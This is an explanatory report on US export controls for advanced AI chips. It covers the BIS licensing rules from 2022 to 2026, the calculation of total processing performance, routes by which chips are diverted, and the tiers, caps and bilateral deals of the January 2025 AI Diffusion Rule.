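# Bilateral deals and tiered global rules for exporting advanced AI chips

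## Chips, licences and diversion: what is being compared

Export controls on AI chips are US rules about who outside the United States may obtain the most powerful processors for training and running AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. The controls began in October 2022 and targeted China. But a chip sold to a company in Malaysia or the Gulf can end up serving a Chinese customer, so the US government has also had to decide how to treat the rest of the world. Since January 2025 it has written and then dropped one set of rules for all countries, made deals with individual governments, and put licence requirements on countries where it sees a high risk that chips will be diverted.

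### Why chips, and why chips made abroad

The stated reasons are mostly military. In its rule of October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) wrote that AI models trained on advanced chips can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems. It added that China wants such models in order to overtake the armed forces of the United States and its allies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule in force since 19 November 2026, also names cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and disinformation. (Its text has "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules had "Artificial Intelligence", because an executive order changed the government's term. The subject is the same.)

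Chips are also easier to police than the other inputs to an AI model. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) takes three properties of computing power from earlier work. It is detectable, because large training runs need buildings full of equipment that use a great deal of electricity. It is excludable, because a government can keep chips from a buyer. It is also quantifiable, because the number of operations a chip performs roughly measures what someone can build with it. Algorithms and trained models are much harder to hold back, because anyone who has the files can copy them.

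Factories outside the United States make most of these chips. The American company NVIDIA designs the best-known ones, and TSMC manufactures them, chiefly in Taiwan, so a chip sold to a buyer in a third country may never enter the United States. US law still reaches it through the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export rules to a chip made abroad if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or of a factory whose key equipment is itself such a product. Advanced chips generally meet that test, so a shipment from Taiwan to Malaysia can need US government permission. In 2023 BIS applied this rule to AI chips bound for particular groups of countries. It now applies to AI chips bound for any country, and the November 2026 rule kept that worldwide reach, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

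### Licence requirements, exceptions and review policies

A licence requirement means that an exporter must get permission from BIS before shipping. It also applies after the first sale, to re-exports from one foreign country to another and to transfers within a country.

An AI chip can require an export licence because of its destination, its buyer or its use. BIS sorts countries into lettered groups, and the 2023 rule required a licence for destinations in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except countries that also belong to the partner groups A:5 or A:6. D:1 lists countries of national security concern, and D:4 lists countries of missile concern. D:5 lists arms-embargoed countries, including China, and chip rules usually add Macau. A company in an unrestricted country may still need a licence if its ultimate parent, the company at the top of its ownership chain, has its headquarters in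 a D:5 country. A chip's use can also trigger the requirement, for example if it will go into a data centre that rents computing power to Chinese firms.

A licence exception is a standing permission to ship without applying, if the exporter meets stated conditions. In 2023 BIS created one called Notified Advanced Computing for weaker data-centre chips and for powerful chips not meant for data centres. To use it for a sale to China, an exporter needed a written purchase order and had to notify BIS before the first shipment. BIS and other agencies then had 25 days to review the notice and could refuse. The exception never covered military buyers. Sales to D:1 and D:4 countries outside D:5 needed no notice. Validated end user status is a similar permission for a single buyer. BIS approves the owner of a data centre in advance, and that owner can then receive chips without a licence for each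 shipment.

If no exception applies, the exporter applies for a licence, and BIS judges the application under a published review policy. A presumption of approval means officials grant the licence unless they find a reason not to, a presumption of denial means they refuse it unless the applicant overcomes that default, and case-by-case review has no default. The 2023 rule set a presumption of denial for shipments to Macau and D:5 countries. It set a presumption of approval for most other destinations, except when the buyer has a parent company from Macau or a D:5 country.

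A licence review policy can change while the licence requirement stays the same. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued that January, moved certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Exporters still needed a licence, but their chance of getting one changed.

The text of the regulations can also differ from what BIS enforces. In July 2026 the regulations still contained a worldwide licence requirement for the most powerful AI chips, left over from the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, that covered sales to countries such as France. BIS was enforcing it only for the older D-group destinations and for buyers with a D:5 or Macau parent, according to *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a rule published in the Federal Register, the US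 government's official journal.

### Measuring a chip: total processing performance

To say which chips are powerful enough to control, BIS uses total processing performance (TPP). The measure replaced an older one in 2023, after companies complained that they could calculate the old one in several ways. For each number format that a chip can handle:

TPP = dense operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation

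The chip's TPP is the highest result across the formats. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works on. Chips process short numbers faster than long ones, and multiplying by the bit length offsets this. "Dense" means the chip performs every operation. NVIDIA's chips can also skip some of the zeros in a suitably prepared model, a feature called sparsity. NVIDIA says this doubles the performance of the standard operations, but TPP excludes this gain.

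The H100, which NVIDIA introduced in 2022, is a good worked example because so much of the debate uses it as a unit of computing power. NVIDIA rates its main version at 1,979 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit format and 3,958 trillion in an 8-bit format. Both figures include a doubling from sparsity, so the first step in the calculation is to halve them.

| Number format | Dense operations per second (trillions) | Bit length | Product |
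|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 67 | 64 | 4,288 |
| 32-bit (standard) | 67 | 32 | 2,144 |
| 16-bit | 989.5 | 16 | 15,832 |
| 8-bit | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 |

The H100 therefore has a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the 4,800 at which a data-centre chip falls into the most tightly controlled class regardless of its size. Chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 can fall into the same class if their performance is high enough relative to their area. BIS added this test to catch chips that were below the old limits but still useful for training military AI. Chips with similar names can have different TPPs, as with the H100 NVL, a slower version of the H100 with a TPP of about 13,400.

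The TPP of many chips can be added together, so a rule can set a limit for a whole data centre or country. Dividing the total by about 15,800 gives the number of H100-equivalents. The November 2026 rule, for example, uses a threshold of 12 million TPP, or roughly 760 H100-equivalents.

Newer chips use up more of a TPP limit. The A100, the H100's predecessor, performs 312 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, which gives 4,992 TPP. The B200, a successor to the H100, performs about 2,250 trillion, which gives 36,000. So 12 million TPP equals about 2,400 A100s, 757 H100s or 333 B200s. A limit on the number of chips would allow more computing power with every new generation, while a TPP limit holds the total constant.

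Total processing performance (TPP) measures a chip's peak arithmetic speed but not its memory, which often determines how fast the chip runs a large model in practice. NVIDIA's H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but 141 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H100's 80. Totals in H100-equivalents are therefore rough.

### Four routes of diversion

Diversion means that exported chips, or their computing power, reach a user or use that the export rules are meant to exclude. It can happen in four ways.

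1. Physical re-export or smuggling. Someone buys chips in a country where the sale is allowed and moves them to an excluded country or buyer.
2. A false or shell end user. The company named on the order is a front, or lies about who will use the chips and for what. The chips may then stay where they are or travel on.
3. A foreign subsidiary of an excluded parent. A Chinese company's unit in Malaysia, say, buys chips in its own name and runs them in Malaysia.
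4. Remote access. A data centre outside China owns the chips, and a Chinese company rents them over a network. The chips never move or change hands.

Smuggling a controlled chip to China without the required licence is an offence whatever the rules for the country it came from. So is making a false statement on export papers, such as naming a false end user. The exporter may be innocent, because its liability often depends on what it knew or should have noticed. For this reason, the 2023 rule also gave exporters five new "red flags", or warning signs to look into before they ship.

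Before 17 November 2023, a Chinese company's subsidiary outside China and Macau could generally buy AI chips without a licence. From that date it needed one. The AI Diffusion Rule later moved this requirement to a different part of the regulations, within a new worldwide requirement. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the rule's new provisions, and for about a year many of the people who had to apply the rules were unsure whether the older requirement still held. Quartz (2026) reported that the issue was whether Chinese AI companies with operations in countries like Malaysia had been able to get high-end chips. On 31 May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) stated that the requirement predated the AI Diffusion Rule and had applied all along. It also allowed bona fide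 data centre operators to keep using chips they already had, until further notice. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) says the guidance resolved an ambiguity created by the retreat from the AI Diffusion Rule.

Remote access stayed open longest. Until 19 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had no licence requirement aimed specifically at renting chips, although other restrictions, such as those on military uses, could still apply to a particular customer. The new rule requires a licence when a data centre provides large amounts of computing power to companies with a D:5 or Macau parent. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the purpose as bringing remote access further into line with the controls on physical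 shipments. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, referred to "loopholes China has been exploiting for years" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). How much of the past renting was lawful is in dispute. The word "loophole" usually implies that something was legal, but Morrison Foerster warn that the new rule also makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that served such customers.

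A shell company can combine these routes by ordering chips and then smuggling them, or by installing them and renting them out. Each route calls for a different check. A customs inspection may find smuggled servers, but it cannot show who is logged in to a data centre in Johor. Chip controls rest on the assumption that someone can verify users after the sale, detect diversion through third countries and keep excluded customers off rented chips. Ansari finds that the controls themselves provide none of these abilities.

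### Deals, licences, listings and tiers

People use the word "bilateral" for three arrangements that work quite differently.

A bilateral deal is an agreement the US government negotiates with one other government, like the one it reached with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in May 2025. The other government gives something in return, such as investment or a promise to police its own exports, and can hold out for better terms.

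BIS decides whether to grant a licence for a named buyer when an exporter applies. The licence covers what one company may receive, and the buyer's government need not take part. BIS can indicate its attitude in advance. In July 2026, it wrote that it intended to look favourably on applications to ship chips and servers to the UAE that involve the Emirati company MGX.

A country listing is a licence requirement that the United States places on named countries without needing their agreement. The November 2026 rule lists Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, on the ground that each presents a higher than normal risk of diversion. Deals and listings are both destination-specific arrangements, since each applies only to one country or a short list of countries.

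A tiered framework is a single published rule that sorts all countries, buyers or order sizes into classes and sets in advance how each class is treated. The main example is the AI Diffusion Rule, which Morrison Foerster call a "tiered, worldwide licensing framework". Under such a rule, a data centre company in Kenya or Poland can look up its class to see which conditions apply. Under a system of deals, the company's position depends on whether its government has a deal and on what the two sides agreed.

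In practice these forms mix. The United States carried out its deal with the UAE through an ordinary rule published in the Federal Register, which moved the UAE from two D groups into A:5, a group of close partners. The rule still requires a licence for AI chips going to the UAE, except for those going to the Emirati government or to companies that BIS has approved by name.

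## Licensing by country before the tiers, 2022 to 2024

Between October 2022 and January 2025 the United States controlled AI chips mainly by listing countries. Exporters needed a licence from BIS to ship to a listed destination, and officials decided each application separately. The first list contained only China. In late 2023 BIS extended it to about 45 destinations, including all six Gulf monarchies but not the main trading hubs of Southeast Asia. The AI Diffusion Rule and later bilateral deals were both meant to change this system.

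### October 2022: a rule for China

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created one new export category for high-performance chips and another for computers that contain them. Exporters needed a licence to ship either to China, and the bureau reviewed most applications under a presumption of denial. The United States acted alone, but the bureau wrote that it would replace its own control if one of the international export control groups adopted a shared one.

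The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already restricted particular Chinese buyers through its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive US goods. It considered 28 of them relevant to the new rule, including four that it linked to supercomputers believed to be used for nuclear weapons work. But the Chinese government works to remove the barriers between civilian research and the defence industry. BIS later wrote that this made it hard for exporters and US officials to tell which sales were purely civilian, so a list of known military buyers would miss many others.

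The new licence requirement changed little outside China. A data centre company in Singapore or Abu Dhabi could generally still buy as many A100s as it could afford, and so could a Chinese company's subsidiary in either place.

The US government began to close this gap before publishing another rule. Between May and July 2023, it told NVIDIA that some sales of its A100 and H100 chips to the Middle East would need a licence. The public learned of the requirement from NVIDIA's next quarterly filing, as reported in Fox Business' *Biden administration restricting Nvidia's sales of AI chips to some countries*.

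### October 2023: more countries, and Chinese companies abroad

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a much wider rule on 17 October 2023, and most of it took effect a month later. BIS added countries because of diversion, citing credible public reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China. It wanted to obstruct these channels, especially in countries with commercial and research ties to China in AI.

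BIS required licences for advanced chip exports to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which it had drawn up for other purposes. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) listed Bahrain, Egypt, Jordan, Kuwait, Oman, Pakistan, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in D:4, the missile list. Vietnam and the five Central Asian states were in D:1. Israel was also in D:4 but was exempt because it belonged to the partner group A:6.

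Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia were in none of the D groups, so local companies there still needed no licence. A missile list is a poor guide to where chips might be diverted. It included Oman and Kuwait but not Singapore or Malaysia, which trade far more electronics and have close business ties with China. The 2023 rule covered none of the five countries that BIS listed in November 2026.

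The other part was the ownership test, which applied even in unlisted countries if the exporter knew the buyer had a parent company from Macau or a D:5 country. BIS was thinking of cases like a Chinese cloud provider building a data centre abroad and using it to keep training models.

The table shows how the two rules treated an order for H100s. It leaves aside sanctions and restrictions on particular buyers.

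| Buyer | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Company in China | Licence, presumption of denial | Licence, presumption of denial |
| Emirati company in the UAE | No licence | Licence, presumption of approval |
| Chinese company's subsidiary in the UAE | No licence | Licence, presumption of denial |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | No licence | No licence |
| Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia | No licence | Licence |

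The ownership test relied on what the exporter knew, so it could miss shell companies. It also did not cover remote access. BIS was aware of this second gap and, in the same rule, asked cloud companies to comment on possible further regulation, including a duty to check who their customers were.

NVIDIA (2023) told investors on the day of the announcement that the rule covered its A100 and H100 chips, as well as the A800 and H800, which it had made for China to stay within the 2022 limits. It warned that the government might not grant licences or decide on them in time, but it expected no meaningful near-term effect on its results because worldwide demand was so strong. If NVIDIA could sell every chip it made, chips it could not sell in a listed country could go to buyers elsewhere, including in countries where exports needed no licence.

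### Approving data centres in advance

Until late 2024, BIS granted validated end user status only for sites in China and India. On 2 October 2024, it added a version for data centres elsewhere, on terms set out in the Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024). The stated purpose was "quick and reliable" export to trusted buyers.

The programme was open to data centres in any country where AI chips needed a licence, such as the Gulf states, Vietnam and Kazakhstan, except D:5 countries. Either the data centre's owner or an exporter acting on its behalf could apply. Each approval covered one country, so a company with sites in both the UAE and Saudi Arabia needed two.

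Applicants had to give BIS a detailed picture of the business. The application included:

- the data centre's current and potential customers, unless the law prevented disclosure
- any dealings with organisations on US sanctions and export control lists
- physical security at each site, and the rules for which employees could enter the building or log in
- plans for cybersecurity, for logging and monitoring activity, and for reporting incidents
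- how much computing power each intended use required
- how the operator would keep prohibited suppliers and their equipment out of the data centre.

The company needed adequate security of its own, and its national government had to assure the United States that the technology would be safe and used securely. A committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy then reviewed the application and the country's export controls. So although BIS approved individual companies, a company had little chance if its government would not cooperate.

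BIS granted approval in a letter, with conditions tailored to the risk. For example, an operator might have to admit US inspectors, bar people working for organisations or countries of concern, and limit how much computing power it provided to such customers. Twice a year, the operator had to report its chip stock, how it was using the chips, and who its customers were. It could not pass the chips to another company in the same country, and BIS could suspend or revoke the approval at any time.

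Unlike the 2023 rule, these conditions covered renting as well as physical smuggling. But they applied only to companies that wanted the approval. A Malaysian data centre could already buy chips without a licence, so it had no reason to join and did not have to send BIS any such report. BIS expected only ten applications to the programme.

### Microsoft and G42

Meanwhile, the US government was working out terms for a single company, G42, an AI firm in Abu Dhabi. G42 wanted advanced US technology, but American officials and lawmakers worried about its links to China. Because the 2023 rule had put the UAE on the list, Washington could refuse G42 the chips it needed.

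In April 2024 Microsoft (2024) announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to move its data platform and other important systems to Microsoft's cloud. According to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft invests $1.5B in UAE-based AI company G42* (2024), G42 also reportedly agreed to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from its AI infrastructure. The same article cites a Bloomberg report that G42 had reached an understanding with the US Commerce Department in 2023 to scale back its presence in China. That June, Lim's *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment* (2024) reported that the White House liked the investment because it pushed Huawei out.

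Microsoft and G42 backed the investment with what they called an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, the agreement was between the two companies, which wrote it in close consultation with the US and Emirati governments. It was not a bilateral deal like the one those governments reached in May 2025. Microsoft wrote in late 2025 that the agreement committed both companies to meet or exceed US standards on cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, data protection and customer checks, though Microsoft has an interest in making these terms sound strict.

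According to The Edge Malaysia, some members of Congress still feared that G42 could pass American technology to China. They asked for an official assessment of the company's ties to China's Communist Party, military and government before the deal went further.

Microsoft still needed an export licence after the agreement. In December 2024, about eight months after the announcement, Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that the US government had approved the export of advanced chips to a Microsoft-operated facility in the UAE. The licence required Microsoft to deny access to personnel from D:5 countries, anyone on the Entity List, the Chinese government, people working for any organisation headquartered in China, and people physically in China. People in China can only use a UAE data centre over a network, so the last condition amounts to a limit on remote access, almost two years before BIS wrote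 a general rule on it.

The amounts licensed were much smaller than those approved for the Gulf in 2025 and 2026. Microsoft says its licences from the Biden administration let it build up the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE, with a mix of A100, H100 and H200 chips. Measured by TPP, that is about 6,800 H100-equivalents.

### What looked wrong by the end of 2024

Companies complained that the system was slow and hard to predict. In a September 2024 interview that Axios cites, Smith called for "clarity and consistency" in US export controls. BIS argued that approving data centres in advance would make exports quick and reliable, which suggests that officials also saw a problem with deciding every shipment separately.

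The published rules did not help much in predicting a decision. From November 2023, licence applications for Emirati buyers without a Chinese parent carried a presumption of approval. Yet Microsoft says it was one of the few companies to obtain licences for the UAE in those years, and credits its substantial work to meet their security conditions. Perhaps few others applied. But if Microsoft is right about the effort involved, "presumption of approval" gave buyers a misleading idea of what they would face.

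Officials also thought that trade would move to wherever a licence was not required. They had seen Chinese companies turn to third countries after the 2022 rule, and had extended the list in 2023 for that reason. Buyers in Malaysia, Singapore and most of the world still needed no licence unless they appeared to be Chinese. BIS could have kept adding countries as evidence of diversion came in, but by then the chips might already have been diverted. In January 2025 it chose to require licences worldwide instead, based on its judgement of where the risk lay, before US prosecutors had brought most of the smuggling cases now on record.

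The last concern was that the 2023 rule did not cap the total number of chips a company or country could buy. In 2023 a commenter asked how the rule's new categories related to an older measure of computers' performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that the older measure added up performance across many chips, while the new categories worked "based on the performance of a single chip". A company in an unlisted country could therefore install 100 H100s or 100,000 under the same rules. In a listed country, officials could limit the quantity on each licence. The lack of a cap mattered more as AI developers trained models on larger clusters, because a permitted buyer abroad might assemble enough chips to train a leading model.

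By October 2024 the Biden administration was considering individual caps for certain countries on export licences for advanced AI chips, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Axios.

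## The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025: tiers, caps and exceptions

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Under the rule, exporters would need a licence to ship the most powerful AI chips to any country. The rule also specified which buyers could skip the licence and which could expect to get one, and it capped the computing power each country and company could receive.

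The rule took effect on 13 January 2025. Companies could use its new exceptions immediately but did not have to meet its new requirements until 15 May. Shortly before that date, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce them. The caps therefore never stopped a shipment, and they can be assessed only from the rule's text and calculations based on it.

The rule also covered model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. BIS required a licence to export the weights of unpublished models trained with at least 10^26 operations, roughly double what the most advanced models of the time had used.

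### Three groups of countries

BIS (2025) sorted countries into three groups. Before filling an order for H100s, an exporter had to find out where the chips were going and where the buyer's ultimate parent had its headquarters.

The allied group was the United States and 18 others: Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and 12 European countries (the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Spain, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland). Under an exception that BIS named Artificial Intelligence Authorization, a company in the group could buy any number of chips without a licence if it and its ultimate parent were both headquartered there. A German data centre with an Indian parent did not qualify, but it could still apply for a licence, and BIS would review the application with a presumption of approval.

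The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described sales to these allies as free of restrictions. This was nearly true, but the buyer had to sign a certificate promising not to pass the chips to anyone outside the group without permission, and not to rent them to outside companies for training models above the 10^26 threshold. The exporter had to send this certificate to BIS only if the buyer was receiving at least 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s.

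The embargoed group was Country Group D:5 and Macau, plus any company, wherever located, whose ultimate parent was headquartered there. BIS kept its presumption of denial for these buyers and excluded them from the new exceptions for data-centre chips.

Every other country was in the middle group. It included India, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and Yemen, and several NATO members, among them Poland, Portugal, Greece and the Baltic states. Buyers there generally needed a licence for large orders. BIS would apply a presumption of approval until the country reached its cap, and a "policy of denial" after that. The law firm Perkins Coie took this to mean certain refusal (*BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, 2025). On paper, that is stricter than the presumption of denial for China.

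The rule put Spain in the allied group and Poland in the middle one. Gibson Dunn, a law firm, reports in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) that BIS considered the governments in the allied group to have taken measures against the diversion of advanced technology. Harithas (2025) infers in *The AI Diffusion Framework* that being a loyal ally was not enough to qualify, and that Washington wanted partners whose re-export controls and enforcement matched its own.

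Most writing on the rule calls the three groups Tier 1, Tier 2 and Tier 3. The label is fair, but it came from law firms and analysts. For example, *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a rule that "partitions the world into three tiers". BIS did not use the word "tier" in the regulations, which list the allied group in a supplement, or in its press release, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025).

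The worldwide licence requirement did not cover every AI chip. BIS kept the 2023 country lists for the weaker class of controlled chips. It also let exporters send powerful chips not meant for data centres, such as high-end gaming cards, to the allied and middle groups without a licence. Another new exception, for chips moving through the supply chain, let private companies outside the embargoed group receive chips to develop, produce or store them, but not to train AI models with them.

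### The cap on each country

BIS gave every country in the middle group the same cap, so India, with 1.4 billion people, had the same limit as Iceland. The cap was 790 million TPP for the three years from 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.

The cap did not renew each year. A country that used all of it in 2025 would have had to wait for BIS to set a new one, and BIS gave no figures for later years. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a web page of questions and answers, cites the fast pace of change in AI as one reason. BIS planned to publish a running total for each country on the same page.

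BIS would calculate the total by adding up the TPP on the licences it granted from 2025 onwards. Chips that had arrived earlier would not count, nor would small orders under the exception described below or chips for validated end users. But if an American company without validated end-user status built a data centre in Malaysia, its licensed chips would use up part of Malaysia's cap.

BIS also required applicants to include a purchase order, and would generally license only the quantity on it. A licence for these chips would normally last one year instead of the usual four. Both changes would have made it harder for a company to reserve part of a country's cap for chips it might never buy.

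How much could a country do with 50,000 H100s? Harithas writes that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on roughly 25,000 A100s. By TPP, that equals about 7,900 H100s, so the cap was more than six times as large. It was even large enough, in principle, to train a model at the 10^26 threshold. Suppose that one company had all 50,000 chips in a single cluster and ran them at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed:

50,000 × 989.5 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 2 × 10^19 operations per second

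At this rate, 10^26 operations take about 58 days. BIS did not forbid ordinary licence holders in the middle group from training a model with that much computation, although it could have added that condition to a licence. Harithas describes the aim as keeping these countries at least a generation behind the leading models. The country cap could do this only if the country's chips were spread among several owners, or if the leading models came to use well over 10^26 operations.

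### Small orders

BIS created the Low Processing Performance exception for small orders. It allowed any buyer outside the embargoed group to receive up to 26.9 million TPP, or about 1,700 H100s, in a calendar year without a licence. According to the White House, the overwhelming majority of chip orders were below this limit, especially those from universities, hospitals and research organisations.

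The limit applied to the ultimate parent that would own the chips, so a company could not increase its allowance by ordering through several subsidiaries or from several suppliers. But the allowance reset every January, which meant one company could buy about 5,100 H100s from 2025 to 2027, none of which counted against the country cap.

Exporters had to ship directly to the buyer, not through a distributor. Before shipping, they needed the buyer's signed statement that it had not yet reached the limit, and they had to send BIS a copy within 30 days after shipping. For a shipment of 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s, they also had to notify BIS beforehand. A buyer that reached the limit had to report this itself.

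Harithas points out that the exception gave buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia, who had needed a licence for any H100 since 2023, a way to buy without one. But it imposed a new limit in Malaysia and Singapore, where local companies had been free to buy any number of chips.

### Universal and national validated end users

Larger data centre companies were meant to use validated end user status, which BIS had opened to data centres worldwide three months earlier. BIS now split this status into a universal and a national version.

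A universal validated end user, or its ultimate parent, had to be headquartered in the allied group. With one approval, it could build data centres anywhere outside the embargoed countries. BIS intended to decide on complete applications within 30 days. Once approved, the company had to give 180 days' notice before the first shipment to a new site and 60 days' notice before moving chips from one country to another.

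BIS set no limit on the number of chips such a company could own. It limited where the company could put them:

- at least 75% of its AI computing power had to be in the allied group
- no more than 7% could be in any one country outside the group
- a company with headquarters in the United States also had to keep at least half of its computing power there.

Under the rule, an American company with a million H100s had to keep at least 500,000 of them in the United States. It could place up to 250,000 in the middle tier, but no more than 70,000 in any one country, so it would need at least four countries to use the whole allowance. A company already at its 7% limit in Malaysia had to install about 13 chips elsewhere for each one it added there. Harithas expected the limit to constrain Oracle, which was planning to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia.

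Companies from the middle group could become national validated end users. As in the 2024 programme, each approval covered a single country. BIS capped the computing power that a company could have installed there, but raised the cap every quarter until 2027. Measured in H100s, the cap started at 40,000 in the first quarter of 2025 and grew by 20,000 a quarter to 120,000 in early 2026, then by 50,000 a quarter to 320,000 at the start of 2027. Each of those later quarterly increases was about as large as a whole country's allowance for three years.

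According to Gibson Dunn, BIS set the figures about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster size it expected developers to need for the most advanced models, which is also why the figures rose.

Each national validated end user had its own cap, separate from the country's, so a country could receive more than the often quoted 50,000 H100s. If India had three such companies in 2027, they could have had 960,000 H100s between them. The country cap mainly limited buyers that had not gone through BIS's security vetting.

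If one company owned the chips and another operated them, both needed approval, and BIS set out 19 paragraphs of conditions. Data centres had to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's standard for cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data, and an outside assessor had to confirm this every year. Server areas could have no windows, and each site needed either guards on patrol at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. Companies needed a plan in case someone seized the chips. They also had to keep Chinese advanced chips and networking equipment out of their supply chains and report nearly all Chinese investment in their business. The main security conditions, on data centres, cybersecurity and staff, had a later deadline of 15 January 2026.

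The table shows which route several buyers would have used.

| Buyer and order | Route | Counts against the country cap? |
|---|---|---|
| French company, 20,000 H100s for France | Exception for the allied group, with a certificate sent to BIS | France has no cap |
| Polish university, 500 H100s | Low-volume exception | No |
| Malaysian company, 5,000 H100s for Malaysia | Licence, presumption of approval until Malaysia reaches its cap | Yes |
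| Indian company, 90,000 H100s for India by the end of 2025 | National validated end user | No |
| American company, 60,000 H100s for India | Universal validated end user, if it owns at least 860,000 H100s in all | No |
| Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, 8 H100s | Licence, presumption of denial | BIS would probably refuse |

### Agreements with other governments

BIS built bilateral agreements into its tiered framework. A government in the middle group could give the United States assurances about protecting advanced chips. If the US government found them adequate, BIS would add the country to a published list and could raise its cap by up to 100%, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025), a law firm's guide to the rule. The maximum cap would then be 1.58 billion TPP, or about 100,000 H100s. According to the White House, such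 agreements would align the other country's policies on export controls, technology security and clean energy with those of the United States. BIS had not put any country on the list when it published the rule.

An agreement could matter even more for a country's data centre companies, because a national validated end user could eventually have 320,000 H100s, while doubling the country cap added only 50,000. BIS was inconsistent about whether approval required an agreement. In one part of the rule, it wrote that it might seek assurances from a government before approving a national validated end user there. In another, it wrote that companies from the middle group were eligible if their government had an arrangement with the United States, which makes the agreement a condition. Covington expected BIS to insist on an agreement in some cases.

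Either government could also end the arrangement. BIS could then revoke the status of national validated end users in that country and, where appropriate, stop universal validated end users from operating there. A company could therefore lose its chip supply because of a dispute between governments, even if it had met every security condition.

Unlike with the later deals, BIS had published the main terms in advance. India and Poland could read what an agreement would bring and how far it could raise their caps. But they would still have had to negotiate what to promise in return, and the US government would have decided whether the promise was good enough.

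### The same caps in newer chips

BIS set its limits in TPP, so they allowed fewer chips with each new generation. Dividing 790 million by the H100's 15,832 TPP gives 49,899 chips. With the B200, at 36,000 TPP, the result is 21,944. Harithas's figures imply about 60,000 TPP for a chip of the GB300 generation, which gives 13,167. (Harithas starts from a round 50,000 H100s and gets 21,987 and 13,192.)

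| Limit | TPP | H100s | B200s | GB300-class chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-volume exception, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 750 | 450 |
| Country cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 49,900 | 21,900 | 13,200 |
| Country cap, doubled by an agreement | 1.58 billion | 99,800 | 43,900 | 26,300 |
| National validated end user, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 | 44,000 | 26,400 |
| National validated end user, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 319,900 | 140,700 | 84,400 |

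Harithas describes the caps as shrinking and says AI hardware performance has been doubling about every 1.9 years. On that trend, the country cap would allow only about 6,400 chips of the kind sold in 2027.

By TPP, 13,200 GB300-class chips have the same computing power as 49,900 H100s, so the country would not lose any. But it would fall behind companies in the allied group, which could replace their chips with better ones and keep adding more. A fixed cap of six times what GPT-4 needed is generous in 2025, but much less so by 2027 if developers elsewhere are using clusters several times larger.

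This problem was less severe for the caps on national validated end users, which more than tripled between the end of 2025 and the start of 2027, much faster than chips were improving. BIS gave companies in the middle group a strong reason to accept its security conditions, since a company outside the programme had to share a fixed amount with everyone else in its country.

### What the rule did about each route of diversion

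The largest change affected smuggling through countries that the 2023 rule had left out, such as Malaysia. A trader there without a licence could no longer order H100s except as a small buyer, and could not use the small-buyer exception to resell them within the country. Harithas sees the caps themselves as a measure against smuggling, because BIS could not police every warehouse and so reduced the number of spare chips that might end up in China.

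Validated end users faced much closer checks. They had to report twice a year, as in the 2024 programme, but also had to track chips in transit and report any theft or loss within 30 days. National validated end users also had to explain how they could verify that chips had stayed in the approved country, for example by timing how quickly the computers containing them responded to signals from nearby secure servers.

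BIS set no general requirement for ordinary licence holders and small buyers to report on the chips after delivery. The uniform cap was also a weak safeguard against smuggling. About 150 countries were in the middle group, many with little use for AI chips. A smuggler could look for one where the cap of 50,000 H100s far exceeded local demand and where BIS would begin with a presumption of approval. The cap counted chips on licences, so the running total would not change if someone smuggled them out of the country.

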